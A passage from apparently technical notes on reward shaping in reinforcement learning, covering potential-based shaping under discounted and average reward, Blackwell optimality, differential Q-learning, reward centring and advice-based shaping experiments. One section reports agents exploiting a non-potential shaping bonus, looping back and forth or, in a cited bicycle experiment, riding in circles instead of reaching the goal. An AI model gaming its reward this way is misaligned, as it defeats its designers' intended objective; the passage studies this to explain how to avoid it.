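F(s,a) = γE Φ(s') − Φ(s).

Unlike the corresponding argument for gains, this one does not require a communicating MDP, because discounted value counts the reward of every action, even one the agent can take only once.

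The proof determines only the expected addition for each state and action. A designer who does not know the transitions needs the same form for every transition. Suppose each state has at least two actions. Let action b lead from s to s', and let every other action in every state leave the agent where it is. An agent that stays at s forever collects F(s,a,s) at each step, so V(s) = F(s,a,s)/(1−γ), and V(s') follows in the same way. The additions for staying therefore determine the potential, Φ(s) = −F(s,a,s)/(1−γ), and the equation for b becomes F(s,b,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The same Φ applies for every choice of s, b and s', so this form holds for all transitions.

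Adding a reward F of any other form can do worse than create a false tie, because it can make every originally optimal policy suboptimal. Under some transition dynamics, an action b is strictly suboptimal in some state s when the reward is −F. Let the original reward be −F plus a bonus for taking b in s, small enough that b remains suboptimal. Adding F leaves only the bonus. Every optimal policy then takes b in s, so none of them was optimal under the original reward.

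*Reward Shaping* calls the converse partial because Ng and his co-authors assumed that the transition dynamics are "complete". The notes add that Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave later proved a similar result under weaker assumptions.

### Total reward with a final state

The 1999 theorem also has a version for γ = 1, which concerns total reward rather than average reward. According to Klassen, this version requires an absorbing state s_0, which the agent can never leave and in which it earns no further reward. The transitions must also be proper, meaning that every policy reaches s_0 with probability 1 from every state.

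Every policy then has gain zero, and its bias is its total reward. The γ = 1 theorem is therefore a result about bias optimality in models where every policy has the same average potential, Φ(s_0). Shaping adds Φ(s_0) − Φ(s) to each policy's total reward starting from s. If Φ(s_0) = 0, this change is −Φ(s), as in the discounted case.

The result for gain is more general because it holds in every finite MDP, with or without a final state, but weaker because it does not guarantee that total reward is preserved. In stay-or-move, which has no common final state, a potential of 10 at y changes the bias-optimal policy.

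A finite horizon offers another way to preserve the ranking of policies by total reward. In the version of the theorem that *Reward Shaping* proves first, the designer also subtracts the final state's potential from the last reward. This removes the leftover term, so the theorem holds without discounting. The same correction is impossible in a process that never ends, because there is no last reward.

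In a bicycle example from Klassen's slides, each move along a row of positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move to the right, which is not potential-based. An agent can then alternate between moving right and left forever, earning 2 − 1 = 1 every two steps. The slides quote a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards a goal, drove in circles of 20 to 50 metres instead.

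This mistake also appears under average reward. The bonus raises the gain of going back and forth from −1 to 1/2, which exceeds the gain of 0 for reaching the goal. A potential that rises by 3 from each position to the next adds the same 3 for moving right but subtracts 3 for moving left, so the gain of going back and forth remains −1.

Adding a constant to rewards can change the optimal policy in tasks with a final state. For example, adding 2 to the reward of every move, but nothing after the goal, would raise the gain of wandering from −1 to 1. The constant is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies only if the agent also receives it at every step in the final state.

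### The exact classes at a fixed discount factor

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that when the transitions and the discount factor are known, two rewards order all policies the same way if and only if one can turn the first into the second by discounted shaping, positive scaling and redistribution over next states. Redistribution leaves the expected reward of each state and action unchanged.

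This class resembles the one for average reward in communicating models, where the order of policies stays the same under scaling, adding a constant, undiscounted shaping and redistribution. The constant is listed separately for average reward because undiscounted shaping cannot produce it.

Two rewards can have the same optimal policies without ordering the rest identically, and Skalse and Abate characterise that larger class too. A reward R_2 has the same optimal policies as R_1 if and only if some function ψ of the state satisfies

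E[R_2(s,a,s') + γψ(s')] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R_1. In other words, a designer can choose any new optimal value function ψ. The optimal actions must then have the reward that makes the two sides equal, and every other action can have any lower reward. The canonical form for average reward allows the same kind of freedom, with the slack of each action in the place of this inequality.

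The two criteria differ in how closely they restrict rewards that an agent collects only once. In stay-or-move, suppose moving from x pays m. The value of staying is 1/(1−γ) in both states, so by the inequality, staying everywhere remains the only optimal policy as long as m is below

1/(1−γ) − γ/(1−γ) = 1.

This limit is the same for every γ. For the gain-optimal policies the limit was 2, because a bonus between 1 and 2 is worth collecting once but not worth returning to collect again.

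### Shaping for one discount factor and scoring by another

Suppose a designer builds the shaping for a discount factor γ0, while the score uses a different γ, greater than zero. One identity describes the effect:

γ0Φ(s') − Φ(s) = (γ0/γ)[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + ((γ0 − γ)/γ)Φ(s).

The equation holds because the coefficients of Φ(s) on the right, −γ0/γ and (γ0 − γ)/γ, add up to −1. The first part on the right is discounted shaping for γ with the potential (γ0/γ)Φ, so it does not affect the ranking of policies. The mismatched shaping therefore ranks policies as if the designer had added the state reward ((γ0 − γ)/γ)Φ(s). This reward penalises time spent in states with a high potential if γ0 < γ and favours it if γ0 > γ.

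Setting γ = 1 gives the case of average reward. What remains of the bracket is an ordinary potential difference, which does not affect the gain, and the state reward becomes −(1−γ0)Φ(s). The matrices give the same result directly:

P*_π[r_π + (γ0P_π − I)Φ] = g_π − (1−γ0)P*_πΦ.

In stay-or-move with Φ(x) = 0, Φ(y) = 10 and γ0 = 0.9, the shaped reward is 9 for moving to y, −10 for moving back, 1 for staying at x and 0 for staying at y. The gain of staying at y drops from 1 to 0 because shaping subtracts 1 at every step there. Under discounting, this penalty offsets the bonus for entering y, but the average reward includes the penalty forever and is unaffected by the one-time bonus. The designer meant the potential to encourage reaching y, but it makes leaving y and never returning gain-optimal.

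The best policy for this shaped reward depends on the discount factor of the score.

| Discount factor of the score | Best policy for the shaped reward |
|---|---|
| Below 8/9 | Move from x, stay at y |
| Between 8/9 and 10/11 | Stay everywhere |
| Above 10/11, and for average reward | Stay at x, move from y |

The policy of staying in every state is optimal for every discount factor without shaping, but when the shaping is built for a discount factor of 0.9, this policy remains optimal only for discount factors between about 0.889 and 0.909.

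The agent loses little in this example, since staying at either state originally gives a reward of 1. If staying at y gave 1.5, the same shaping would lower that reward to 0.5. A gain-optimal agent would then move to x and stay there, receiving an average original reward of 1 instead of 1.5. In general, the loss in original gain is at most (1−γ0) times the range of Φ, because the average potentials of two policies cannot differ by more than that range.

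Whether γ0 is close enough to γ depends on how far γ is from 1. With γ0 = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, the state reward is only about −0.009Φ(s) per step. But an agent that stays in one state collects this reward with a total discounted weight of 1,000, so the distortion adds up to about nine times the potential. At the same γ, undiscounted shaping (γ0 = 1) would distort the score by only about the potential itself.

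### Why the effect of undiscounted shaping remains near γ = 1

For γ0 = 1 the identity becomes

Φ(s') − Φ(s) = (1/γ)[γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + ((1−γ)/γ)Φ(s).

Undiscounted shaping is therefore equivalent, at discount factor γ, to adding the state reward ((1−γ)/γ)Φ(s). This reward tends to zero as γ approaches 1, but the number of steps that carry substantial weight grows at the same rate as the reward shrinks, so undiscounted shaping is not necessarily harmless even for discount factors close to 1. In stay-or-move with Φ(y) = 10, the two effects balance as follows.

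| γ | Equivalent reward per step at y | Discounted total for staying at y forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.111 | 11.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.101 | 10.10 |
| 0.999 | 0.01001 | 10.01 |

For a general policy π, the discounted value after shaping is

V_γ − Φ/γ + (1/γ)(1−γ)[Φ + γP_πΦ + γ²P_π²Φ + …].

Apart from the factor 1/γ, the last term is a weighted average of the potentials along the trajectory. As γ approaches 1, it tends to the long-run average P*_πΦ, like the weighted average in the expansion of V_γ. The total change therefore tends to P*_πΦ − Φ, which is also the change in the bias.

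Any difference in gain still outweighs this change once γ is close enough to 1, but between policies with the same gain, the change can decide the ranking at every discount factor near 1. In the example, moving from x and then staying at y has the shaped value 10 + γ/(1−γ), while staying at x has 1/(1−γ), which is 9 lower for every γ. Shaping therefore changes the only Blackwell-optimal policy from staying everywhere to moving from x and staying at y.

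Because shaping does not change gains, a policy that is Blackwell-optimal for the shaped reward is still gain-optimal for the original one. If only one deterministic policy is gain-optimal, it is also the only deterministic Blackwell-optimal policy, before and after shaping. At any fixed γ, a policy that is optimal for the shaped reward has an original discounted value that is below the optimum by at most the range of Φ divided by γ. This follows from the formula above, since two weighted averages of Φ differ by at most its range.

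### The Blackwell discount factor

Shaping can change how close to 1 a discount factor must be to find the Blackwell-optimal policies, even when it leaves those policies unchanged. Grand-Clément and Petrik studied this requirement for unshaped rewards in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. Their Blackwell discount factor γ_bw is a threshold below 1 such that, for every larger γ, all discounted-optimal policies are Blackwell-optimal, and they prove that every finite MDP has one. Knowing γ_bw, or an upper bound on it, makes it possible to find a Blackwell-optimal policy by solving a single discounted problem, for which fast general methods exist. In the examples here, γ_bw is the lowest such threshold.

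The definition of a Blackwell-optimal policy already contains a threshold, but a weaker one than γ_bw. The policy stays optimal above that threshold, but other optimal policies there may not be Blackwell-optimal. For example, suppose one route gives rewards of 1, −4 and 4, then nothing, while another gives no rewards. The difference in value is 1 − 4γ + 4γ² = (1 − 2γ)². The first route is optimal for every γ, so its threshold is 0. At γ = 1/2, however, the two routes tie, so solving the problem at that discount factor could produce the second route, which is not Blackwell-optimal. Here γ_bw is 1/2.

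Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. The first pays 0 and leads to a state that pays 1 at every step forever. The second pays 2 and leads to a state that pays 0 forever. Their discounted values are γ/(1−γ) and 2, so the first is better when γ exceeds 2/3. The first action is also the only gain-optimal choice and the only Blackwell-optimal one.

Undiscounted shaping with Φ(y) = k and a potential of zero elsewhere changes the reward for the first action from 0 to k and leaves all other rewards alone. The first action is then better when γ/(1−γ) exceeds 2 − k. For k below 2 this gives

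γ_bw = (2 − k)/(3 − k).

| Φ(y) | Reward for the first action | Blackwell discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 (no shaping) | 0 | 2/3 |
| −7 | −7 | 0.9 |
| −997 | −997 | 0.999 |

The first action is Blackwell-optimal in every row. A discount factor of γ = 0.8 is high enough to make it discounted-optimal under the original reward, but not when Φ(y) = −7. The first action then has value 4 − 7 = −3, compared with 2 for the second, and choosing the second lowers the gain from 1 to 0.

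Grand-Clément and Petrik also derive an upper bound on γ_bw for models with rational rewards and transition probabilities. They treat γ_bw as a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1, and the polynomial's coefficients limit how close two distinct roots can be. The bound depends on the rewards, so a designer who adds shaping has to recompute it.

A well-chosen potential can remove the threshold. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) recalls the classical result that the discount factors from 0 to 1 split into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. The delivery van problem has three such intervals. From the depot, local work is worth 2/(1−γ), setting out and selling at the roadside is worth 5γ/(1−γ²), and setting out and trying for the town is worth 12γ²/[(1−γ)(2+γ+γ²)].

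| Discount factor | Best choice at the depot | Best choice on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Local work | Sell at the roadside |
| 2/3 to about 0.796 | Set out | Sell at the roadside |
| Above about 0.796 | Set out | Try for the town |

The van's Blackwell discount factor is therefore about 0.796. With the canonical potential h, the best immediate reward is 3 in every state, and only the actions in the last row of the table earn it. A policy that always takes these actions collects 3 per step, which no other policy can match at any discount factor. The three intervals therefore become one, and γ_bw falls to 0.

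The same holds in any MDP whose highest gain g is the same from every state. After shaping with a solution h of the average optimality equation, the discounted-optimal policies for every γ are those that always take zero-slack actions. The drawback is that all these policies are Blackwell-optimal for the shaped reward, including any that had a lower bias before shaping.

### Nearby classes that share only constants

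The discounted classes approach the class for gain as γ approaches 1. Consider additions F(s,a) to the expected rewards of a communicating MDP with N states. For gain, the additions that shift all policies equally have the form c + E Φ(s') − Φ(s), and this class is an N-dimensional space. For a fixed γ, the additions that do so have the form γE Φ(s') − Φ(s). This space also has dimension N, because only Φ = 0 produces a zero addition. If Φ is nonzero, then at a state where its absolute value is largest, γE Φ(s') is too small in absolute value to cancel Φ(s).

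Any potential can be split into a constant and a function Ψ that is zero at one chosen state. Writing Φ = Ψ − c/(1−γ) gives

γE Φ(s') − Φ(s) = c + γE Ψ(s') − Ψ(s).

If c and Ψ stay fixed while γ approaches 1, the right-hand side tends to c + E Ψ(s') − Ψ(s), which is the form for gain. Since both spaces have the same dimension, the discounted space converges to the one for gain.

For any two different discount factors, however, the spaces may have very little in common. Suppose F belongs to the space for γ1 with potential Φ1 and to the space for γ2 with potential Φ2. Setting the two forms equal gives

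E[γ1Φ1(s') − γ2Φ2(s')] = Φ1(s) − Φ2(s) for every action.

The right-hand side does not depend on the action, so the agent's choice cannot affect the expected next value of the function u = γ1Φ1 − γ2Φ2. If the transitions are sufficiently varied, meaning that only constant functions have this property, then u equals some constant k, and the equation gives Φ1 − Φ2 = k as well. Solving these two equations gives Φ1 = k(1−γ2)/(γ1−γ2), which is constant, so F is too. The same calculation shows that each discounted space shares only constants with the space for gain.

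Stay-or-move satisfies the condition. From x the agent can choose either x or y as the next state, so u(x) must equal u(y). There are four state-action pairs, and each class is a plane in a four-dimensional space. Any two of these planes intersect exactly in the line of constants. As γ approaches 1, the planes rotate about that line towards the plane for gain. The additions for Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 1 are as follows.

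| Class | Stay at x | Move from x | Stay at y | Move from y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | −0.01 | −1 |
| Gain | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The delivery van example also satisfies the condition. At the depot, the driver can stay or go to the road, so u(depot) = u(road). On the road, the driver can return to the depot or try for the town, so u(town) must then equal u(depot) too. By contrast, if each state has only one action, there is only one policy to rank, so every addition belongs to every discounted class.

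Skalse and Abate prove that, unless the transitions are of a kind they class as trivial, anything that discounted shaping leaves unchanged for one discount factor is too ambiguous to determine the optimal policies for another. Observing behaviour at two discount factors can therefore reveal more about a reward than observing it at one.

### Which changes preserve which best policies

In the table below, "yes" means the change preserves the set of best policies for every original reward, and "no" means it can alter this set in some models. The constant applies at every step, including steps in a final state, and the fixed γ is greater than zero. Redistribution assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities exactly.

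The row for changes outside end components has "yes" for gain and "no" for everything else. In the version of stay-or-move without a move from y, for example, the reward m for moving from x does not affect any gain. But under bias, Blackwell optimality or discounted reward at any fixed γ, moving becomes the best choice at x once m exceeds 1.

| Change to the reward | Gain | Bias | Blackwell | Fixed γ |
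|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add a constant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undiscounted shaping | Yes | No, unless P*_πΦ is the same for all gain-optimal policies | No | No: equivalent to adding ((1−γ)/γ)Φ(s) |
| Discounted shaping built for γ0 | No: gain falls by (1−γ0)P*_πΦ | No | No | Yes if γ = γ0, otherwise no |
| Change rewards outside end components | Yes | No | No | No |
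| Redistribute over next states | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

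## Shaping in average-reward learning algorithms

Undiscounted shaping does not change any policy's gain, so the policies a gain-maximising algorithm should find stay the same. Designers add shaping to help the algorithm find those policies sooner. A learning algorithm does not know the transition probabilities, so it estimates values from the states and rewards it observes, and shaping affects those estimates from the first step.

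### R-learning and differential Q-learning

R-learning and differential Q-learning both look for gain-optimal policies by trial and error. Each keeps an estimate ρ of the highest gain and a table Q with one entry per state-action pair. The correct entry is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − g + E h(s'),

where h solves the average optimality equation. The largest entry for s is then h(s), and every other entry falls short of it by that action's slack.

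When the agent takes a in s, receives r and arrives in s', the algorithm computes the temporal-difference (TD) error,

δ = r − ρ + max Q(s',·) − Q(s,a),

which compares a fresh estimate of the action's value with the old one. Both algorithms then add αδ to Q(s,a), where α is a small step size. They differ in how they update ρ.

R-learning, which Anton Schwartz introduced in 1993, moves its estimate ρ of the average reward a small step towards r + max Q(s',·) − max Q(s,·), but only if the action a taken in s had the highest estimated value there. When the Q-values are correct, the expected value of this target is the optimal average reward g minus the slack of a, which is max Q(s,·) − Q(s,a). Updating ρ after suboptimal exploratory actions would therefore pull it below g.

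Differential Q-learning, which Wan, Naik and Sutton introduced in 2020, adds ηαδ to its reward-rate estimate ρ after every step, where η is a positive constant, α is the step size and δ is the temporal-difference error. At the correct values, the expected value of δ is zero for every action, so exploration does not distort ρ.

*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes differential Q-learning as provably convergent and R-learning as lacking convergence theory. Mahadevan's 1996 survey, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tested R-learning on a grid world and a simulated robot and found that it was sensitive to how the agent explored and could settle into suboptimal cycles.

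The delivery van example shows how differential Q-learning passes value backwards. Let α = 0.1 and η = 0.5. Every estimate starts at zero, and the van starts in town.

1. The driver sells for 12 and returns to the depot. The TD error is 12, so Q(town, sell) rises to 1.2 and ρ to 0.6.
2. The driver sets out. The reward is 0 and the road has no value yet, so the TD error is −0.6. Q(depot, set out) falls to −0.06 and ρ to 0.57.
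3. The driver tries for the town and gets there. The TD error is 1.2 − 0.57 = 0.63, so Q(road, try) rises to 0.063.

Some of the value of the sale has now reached the road, and it takes another trip to reach the depot.

Each update changes ρ by η times the change in one entry of Q, so ρ minus η times the sum of all entries never changes. If the algorithm converges to ρ = 3 for the van, the five entries of Q must sum to 3/0.5 = 6, whereas the correct entries with h(depot) = 0 sum to 13. Every learned entry is therefore 1.4 lower than the correct one, which does not affect the choice of action.

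### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that discounted shaping has the same effect on discounted Q-learning as adding the potential to its initial values. The same argument works for differential Q-learning with undiscounted shaping.

Compare two learners that go through the same states and actions. The first receives shaped rewards and starts from some table Q. The second receives the original rewards and starts from Q(s,a) + Φ(s). Both start with the same ρ. The first learner's TD error is

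r + Φ(s') − Φ(s) − ρ + max Q(s',·) − Q(s,a) = r − ρ + max [Q(s',·) + Φ(s')] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)].

The right-hand side is the second learner's TD error. Both learners therefore change the same entry by the same amount and make the same change to ρ. After the update, their tables still differ by exactly Φ, so the same argument applies at every later step.

The assumption that both learners take the same actions is also justified. In each state s, the second learner's action values are all higher by Φ(s), so the differences between them are the same as the first learner's. The two learners therefore behave identically if they take the action with the highest value, or explore with probabilities that depend only on differences in value.

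For the van, let Φ be the canonical potential, which is 0 at the depot, 3 on the road and 9 in town. The three steps above then give these TD errors.

| Step | Original rewards, Q starts at 0 | Shaped rewards, Q starts at 0 | Original rewards, Q starts at Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell in town | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Set out | −0.6 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Reach the town | 0.63 | 6.01 | 6.01 |

The equivalence also holds for R-learning because its target for ρ contains max Q(s',·) − max Q(s,·), which cancels the potential difference in the same way.

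Any benefit a tabular learner gets from shaping with a state potential could also come from initializing its table differently. Convergence does not depend on the initial table, so a poor potential can delay learning but cannot change the gain of the policy the algorithm eventually finds.

In average-reward shaping, a constant potential has no effect because it cancels in every difference, whereas in discounted shaping it shifts every reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* uses such a shift to make shaping guide exploration better when a neural network's starting values would be awkward to change. In differential Q-learning, starting the average-reward estimate ρ above every reward can have a similar effect. The first TD errors are then negative, so actions the agent has tried look worse than untried ones.

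### When the average comes from observed rewards

Some algorithms estimate the average reward directly, by moving ρ a fraction β of the way towards each observed reward. The two learners are then no longer equivalent, because they average different rewards. With β = 0.05, the first step of the van example moves the shaped learner's ρ to 0.15 and the other learner's to 0.6. Their next TD errors are 2.85 and 2.4, and from then on their tables no longer differ by exactly Φ.

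The disagreement stays small if β is small. Let e be the shaped learner's ρ minus the other's. Each step replaces e by (1−β)e + β[Φ(s') − Φ(s)]. Adding up these changes from a start at zero gives

e = β[Φ(s_T) − a weighted average of the earlier potentials].

The disagreement in ρ is at most β times the range of Φ. If ρ is instead the plain average of all rewards so far, the disagreement is [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)]/T, which tends to zero. A designer can also restore the exact equivalence by averaging the original rewards and using the shaped ones only in the TD error.

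Averaging observed rewards has another drawback, unrelated to shaping. The average includes exploratory steps, so it estimates the gain of the exploring agent, not the best policy. If the estimate ρ stays below the best policy's gain g, an undiscounted learner's values keep rising instead of converging.

### Reward centring

Discounted algorithms can also subtract an estimate of the average reward from each reward, a technique that Naik and colleagues introduced in 2024 as reward centring. The expansion of the discounted value V_γ contains the term g/(1−γ), which centring removes. For the van's best policy at γ = 0.99, this term is 300. The discounted values are about 296.2 at the depot and 305.3 in town, so the algorithm must learn this large offset as well as the difference of about 9 between the two states. After centring, the values are about −3.8 and 5.3, close to the biases of −3.75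 and 5.25.

Adding a constant c to every reward shifts discounted values by c/(1−γ) but leaves centred values unchanged, as *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) notes. Once the average-reward estimate has settled, centring subtracts a constant from every reward, so it preserves the best policies under every criterion considered here. With discounting, an error in the estimate is less harmful than without it, because the error shifts every value by the same finite amount.

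This may help to explain why centring with a moving average of observed rewards can perform as well as centring with TD errors, even though TD errors have a theoretical advantage when the agent learns about one policy while following another. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports this result for soft actor-critic, a deep learning method for continuous control. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tests centring based on TD errors and two alternatives, and scores all algorithms by average reward.

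With neural networks, TD-based centring can become unstable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) traces this to the difference between the TD error computed from the formula and the change an update actually makes to the predictions. In tabular methods, the change is exactly α times the TD error, and the convergence proof relies on this. In a deep network, this equality may not hold. The paper finds that updating the average from the actual changes reduces the instability.

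A designer can combine centring with discounted shaping, but the estimated average is then the average of the shaped rewards. For the van with γ = 0.99 and the canonical potential, the average potential under the best policy is 3.75, so the average shaped reward is 3 − 0.01 × 3.75 = 2.9625. The ranking of policies by discounted value does not change, but the designer has to average the original rewards to measure the gain.

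*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, which also deals with robots that fall over and have to be reset, reports that performance can depend significantly on which transition carries the reset penalty. One explanation is that moving the penalty is a form of shaping. Moving a penalty of 10 from the step into the fallen state to the step out of it adds 10 to the reward on entry and subtracts 10 on exit, which is undiscounted shaping with a potential of 10 in the fallen state. This changes no policy's gain, but the learner starts out as if falling were 10 units better than before.

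### Potentials that change during training

New shaping methods still commonly use the discounted form. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text to build a potential, and keeps improving the potential during training. The paper notes that earlier work proved discounted shaping preserves the optimal policies even if the potential changes over time.

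Let Φ_t be the potential in use at step t, and add Φ_(t+1)(s_(t+1)) − Φ_t(s_t) to the reward. Over N steps the additions telescope to Φ_N(s_N) − Φ_0(s_0), so average-reward gains are unchanged as long as the potentials stay within fixed bounds. The value added on entering a state and the value subtracted on leaving it must come from the same version of the potential. If each step's difference is computed entirely with the latest version, the agent gains Φ_t(s) on entering a state and loses Φ_(t+1)(s) on leaving it. These amounts cancel only once the potential has stopped changing.

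### Potentials that depend on the action

Jiang and co-authors use a potential Φ(s,a) for each state-action pair because a designer may want to recommend an action rather than a state. They describe their method as the first framework for reward shaping in average-reward learning, although researchers had used potentials to solve mean-payoff games since 1988.

Let Q* be the correct table for the original reward, and let a*(s') be the best action in s' according to Q*. Jiang and colleagues add

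F(s,a,s') = Φ(s', a*(s')) − Φ(s,a)

to the reward. Their theorem states that Q̂ = Q* − Φ then satisfies

Q̂(s,a) = E[r + F(s,a,s') + Q̂(s', a*(s'))] − g.

Substituting the definitions proves it. On the right, Φ(s', a*(s')) cancels because it has a plus sign in F and a minus sign in Q̂. This leaves E[r + Q*(s', a*(s'))] − g − Φ(s,a), which equals Q*(s,a) − Φ(s,a). The gain g is unchanged because the best policy always takes a*, so its added rewards telescope.

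This does not hold for other policies. An agent that takes a in s receives Φ(s, a*(s)) on arrival but loses Φ(s,a) on leaving. Shaping therefore changes a policy's gain by the long-run average of Φ(s, a*(s)) − Φ(s,a), and the shaped problem can have a different optimal policy.

For example, a designer who wants to discourage local work might give it a potential of −10 at the van's depot and give everything else a potential of zero. The best action at the depot is to set out, which has zero potential, so the shaping reward for local work is 0 − (−10) = 10. The potential meant to discourage local work therefore raises its reward from 2 to 12 per step, which is more than the 3 per step of the best original policy.

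The learner can still recover the right policy if it chooses the action with the highest Q̂(s,a) + Φ(s,a), as Jiang and co-authors prescribe.

| Action at the depot | Q̂ | Φ | Q̂ + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local work | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Set out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Q̂ alone favours local work, but the sum favours setting out. The paper stresses that the aim is not to learn the optimal policy of the shaped problem.

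A learner does not know a* in advance, so Jiang and colleagues use the action that currently maximises Q̂ + Φ. In a table, this makes the method identical to unshaped differential Q-learning. Writing Q for Q̂ + Φ, the TD error is

r + Φ(s',a*) − Φ(s,a) + Q̂(s',a*) − ρ − Q̂(s,a) = r − ρ + max Q(s',·) − Q(s,a).

If Q̂ starts at zero, Q starts at Φ, so the advice sets the starting values and experience then corrects them. With a neural network the equivalence is no longer exact, but the method lets a designer start from the advice without finding network weights that reproduce it.

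The paper also claims that Q̂ is the unique solution of its equation, but adding the same number to every entry raises both sides equally and so gives another solution. The solution can therefore be unique only up to a constant, which does not affect the chosen action. In models such as stay-or-move, solutions can differ by more than a constant, but each still gives gain-optimal actions.

An algorithm can also read its policy from the wrong table when rewards are discounted. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method that converted arbitrary rewards into differences of action-dependent potentials, and reports that later work showed this conversion could change the optimal policy. That later work proposed reducing the shaping rewards to zero by the end of training.

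### Turning advice into a potential

Choosing numbers for Φ by hand requires some knowledge of how large the rewards are. Jiang and co-authors instead start from a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for finding trash. People tend to drop trash, so a user might advise the robot to always keep the human visible.

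The algorithm first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the sequence of states and detects when the agent violates the formula. It then combines the automaton with the MDP and finds the winning region, the set of all state-action pairs from which the agent can avoid a violation with certainty. Computing this region requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

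Looking ahead matters because a robot that sees the human now may not be able to guarantee seeing them on the next step. If the human could disappear into a side room, the pair is outside the winning region.

Every pair in the winning region gets the same potential C, and every other pair gets a lower one. For the robot, C is 1, and the potential outside the region is minus the distance to the nearest state in it. Some formulas may require the potential to depend on the automaton's state too. The paper avoids this by using only formulas that require some condition to hold at every step.

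### Experiments with correct and incorrect advice

Jiang and colleagues compare their method with unshaped differential Q-learning, which they call the baseline, and with shielding, which blocks any action that goes against the advice.

In the first experiment, the robot sweeps a grid of rooms and a corridor, and can move up to three cells per step. The advice is to stay in the kitchen. When trash appears only there, shielding performs well from the start and shaping soon catches up. Both learn much faster than the baseline. When trash also appears in some corridor cells, shielding again starts ahead, but the robot never finds the corridor trash because the shield blocks the actions that lead away from the kitchen. With shaping, the robot learns to sweep the corridor as well and ends with a better policy. The results are averages over 100 runs of 10,000 steps.

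Shielding does best over 100,000 steps when the advice is to keep the human visible and trash appears only where the human has been. Neither shaping nor the baseline reaches the optimal average. The agent continues to explore throughout, and a single exploratory move can make it lose sight of the human.

When trash also appears in the corridor, the user can add the advice to stay there. The two pieces of advice conflict whenever the human goes into a room. A shield that enforced both would then leave no permitted action, so the shield used enforces only the first and misses the reward in the corridor. Shaping adds the two potentials and outperforms both alternatives.

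The second task is a version of cart pole, in which a cart must balance a pole by moving left or right. The usual task ends when the pole falls or the cart leaves a set range. This version never ends and gives a reward of 1 for each step when the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole is nearly upright. In most trials, the baseline fails to solve the task in a reasonable time, because a cart that wanders out of range receives no reward and is never reset. Advice to stay in range helps both shaping and shielding considerably. If the advice gives the range as 2 units instead of 2.4, shielding restricts the cart too much and receives less reward than shaping.

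The third task is a 6-by-6 grid with a reward of 100 in one corner. The agent reappears in a random cell after reaching the reward, and also reappears elsewhere if it has not reached it within 100 steps. The advice is to move only down or right. Without obstacles, shielding learns fastest. When a wall makes it impossible to reach the reward from some cells by moving only down or right, shielding no longer reaches the highest average reward, but shaping still learns faster than the baseline. A hand-made potential equal to minus the distance to the reward performs about as well as the one from the formula. These results are also averages over 100 runs.

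The starting-value argument explains why incorrect advice harmed shielding more. Under shaping, the agent can still try an action that the advice discourages, and each trial corrects the action's value. A shield prevents those trials, so the agent cannot learn that the advice is wrong. The speed comparison with the baseline is less conclusive because both methods use information about the environment's transitions that the baseline does not have.

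### Potentials close to h

After shaping with a state potential Φ, h − Φ solves the average optimality equation. If Φ is within d of h in every state, the span of h − Φ is at most 2d. In the van example, h has a span of 9. A rough guess for Φ of 0 at the depot, 4 on the road and 8 in town makes h − Φ equal to 0, −1 and 1 in those states, which reduces the span to 2.

The span matters because it appears in bounds on how much data a learner needs. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, consider a learner that can request a sample of the next state for any state-action pair. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner knows them. To find a policy whose gain is within ε of the highest, the best methods need about

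SA(span(h) + 1)/ε²

samples in total, up to logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and h is the optimal bias. A lower bound shows that no method can improve substantially on this for all problems with a given span.

The bound assumes that the learner knows the expected rewards, but the expected shaped reward contains E Φ(s'), which depends on the transition probabilities that the learner is trying to estimate. The bound therefore does not imply that a potential close to h reduces the number of samples in the same proportion.

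The same conclusion holds more generally, because a learner that knows Φ can add the potential differences to its observed rewards or subtract them without taking new samples. The minimum number of samples it needs to find a good policy is therefore the same with or without shaping. Knowing a good Φ may itself be useful, but adding it to the reward provides no further information.

The plug-in approach estimates the transition probabilities from samples and then solves the estimated model. Shaping leaves every policy's gain in the estimated model unchanged, by the same matrix identity as in the true model. The same policies are therefore gain-optimal with or without shaping, which can only break ties among them.

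Shaping also does not reduce the noise that remains late in learning. Once the table holds the correct values, the TD error when the van tries for the town is 9 − 3 − 3 = 3 if it succeeds and 3 − 3 − 3 = −3 if it fails. By the equivalence above, these errors are the same with any potential, so a learner must average out this noise no matter how good its starting values were.

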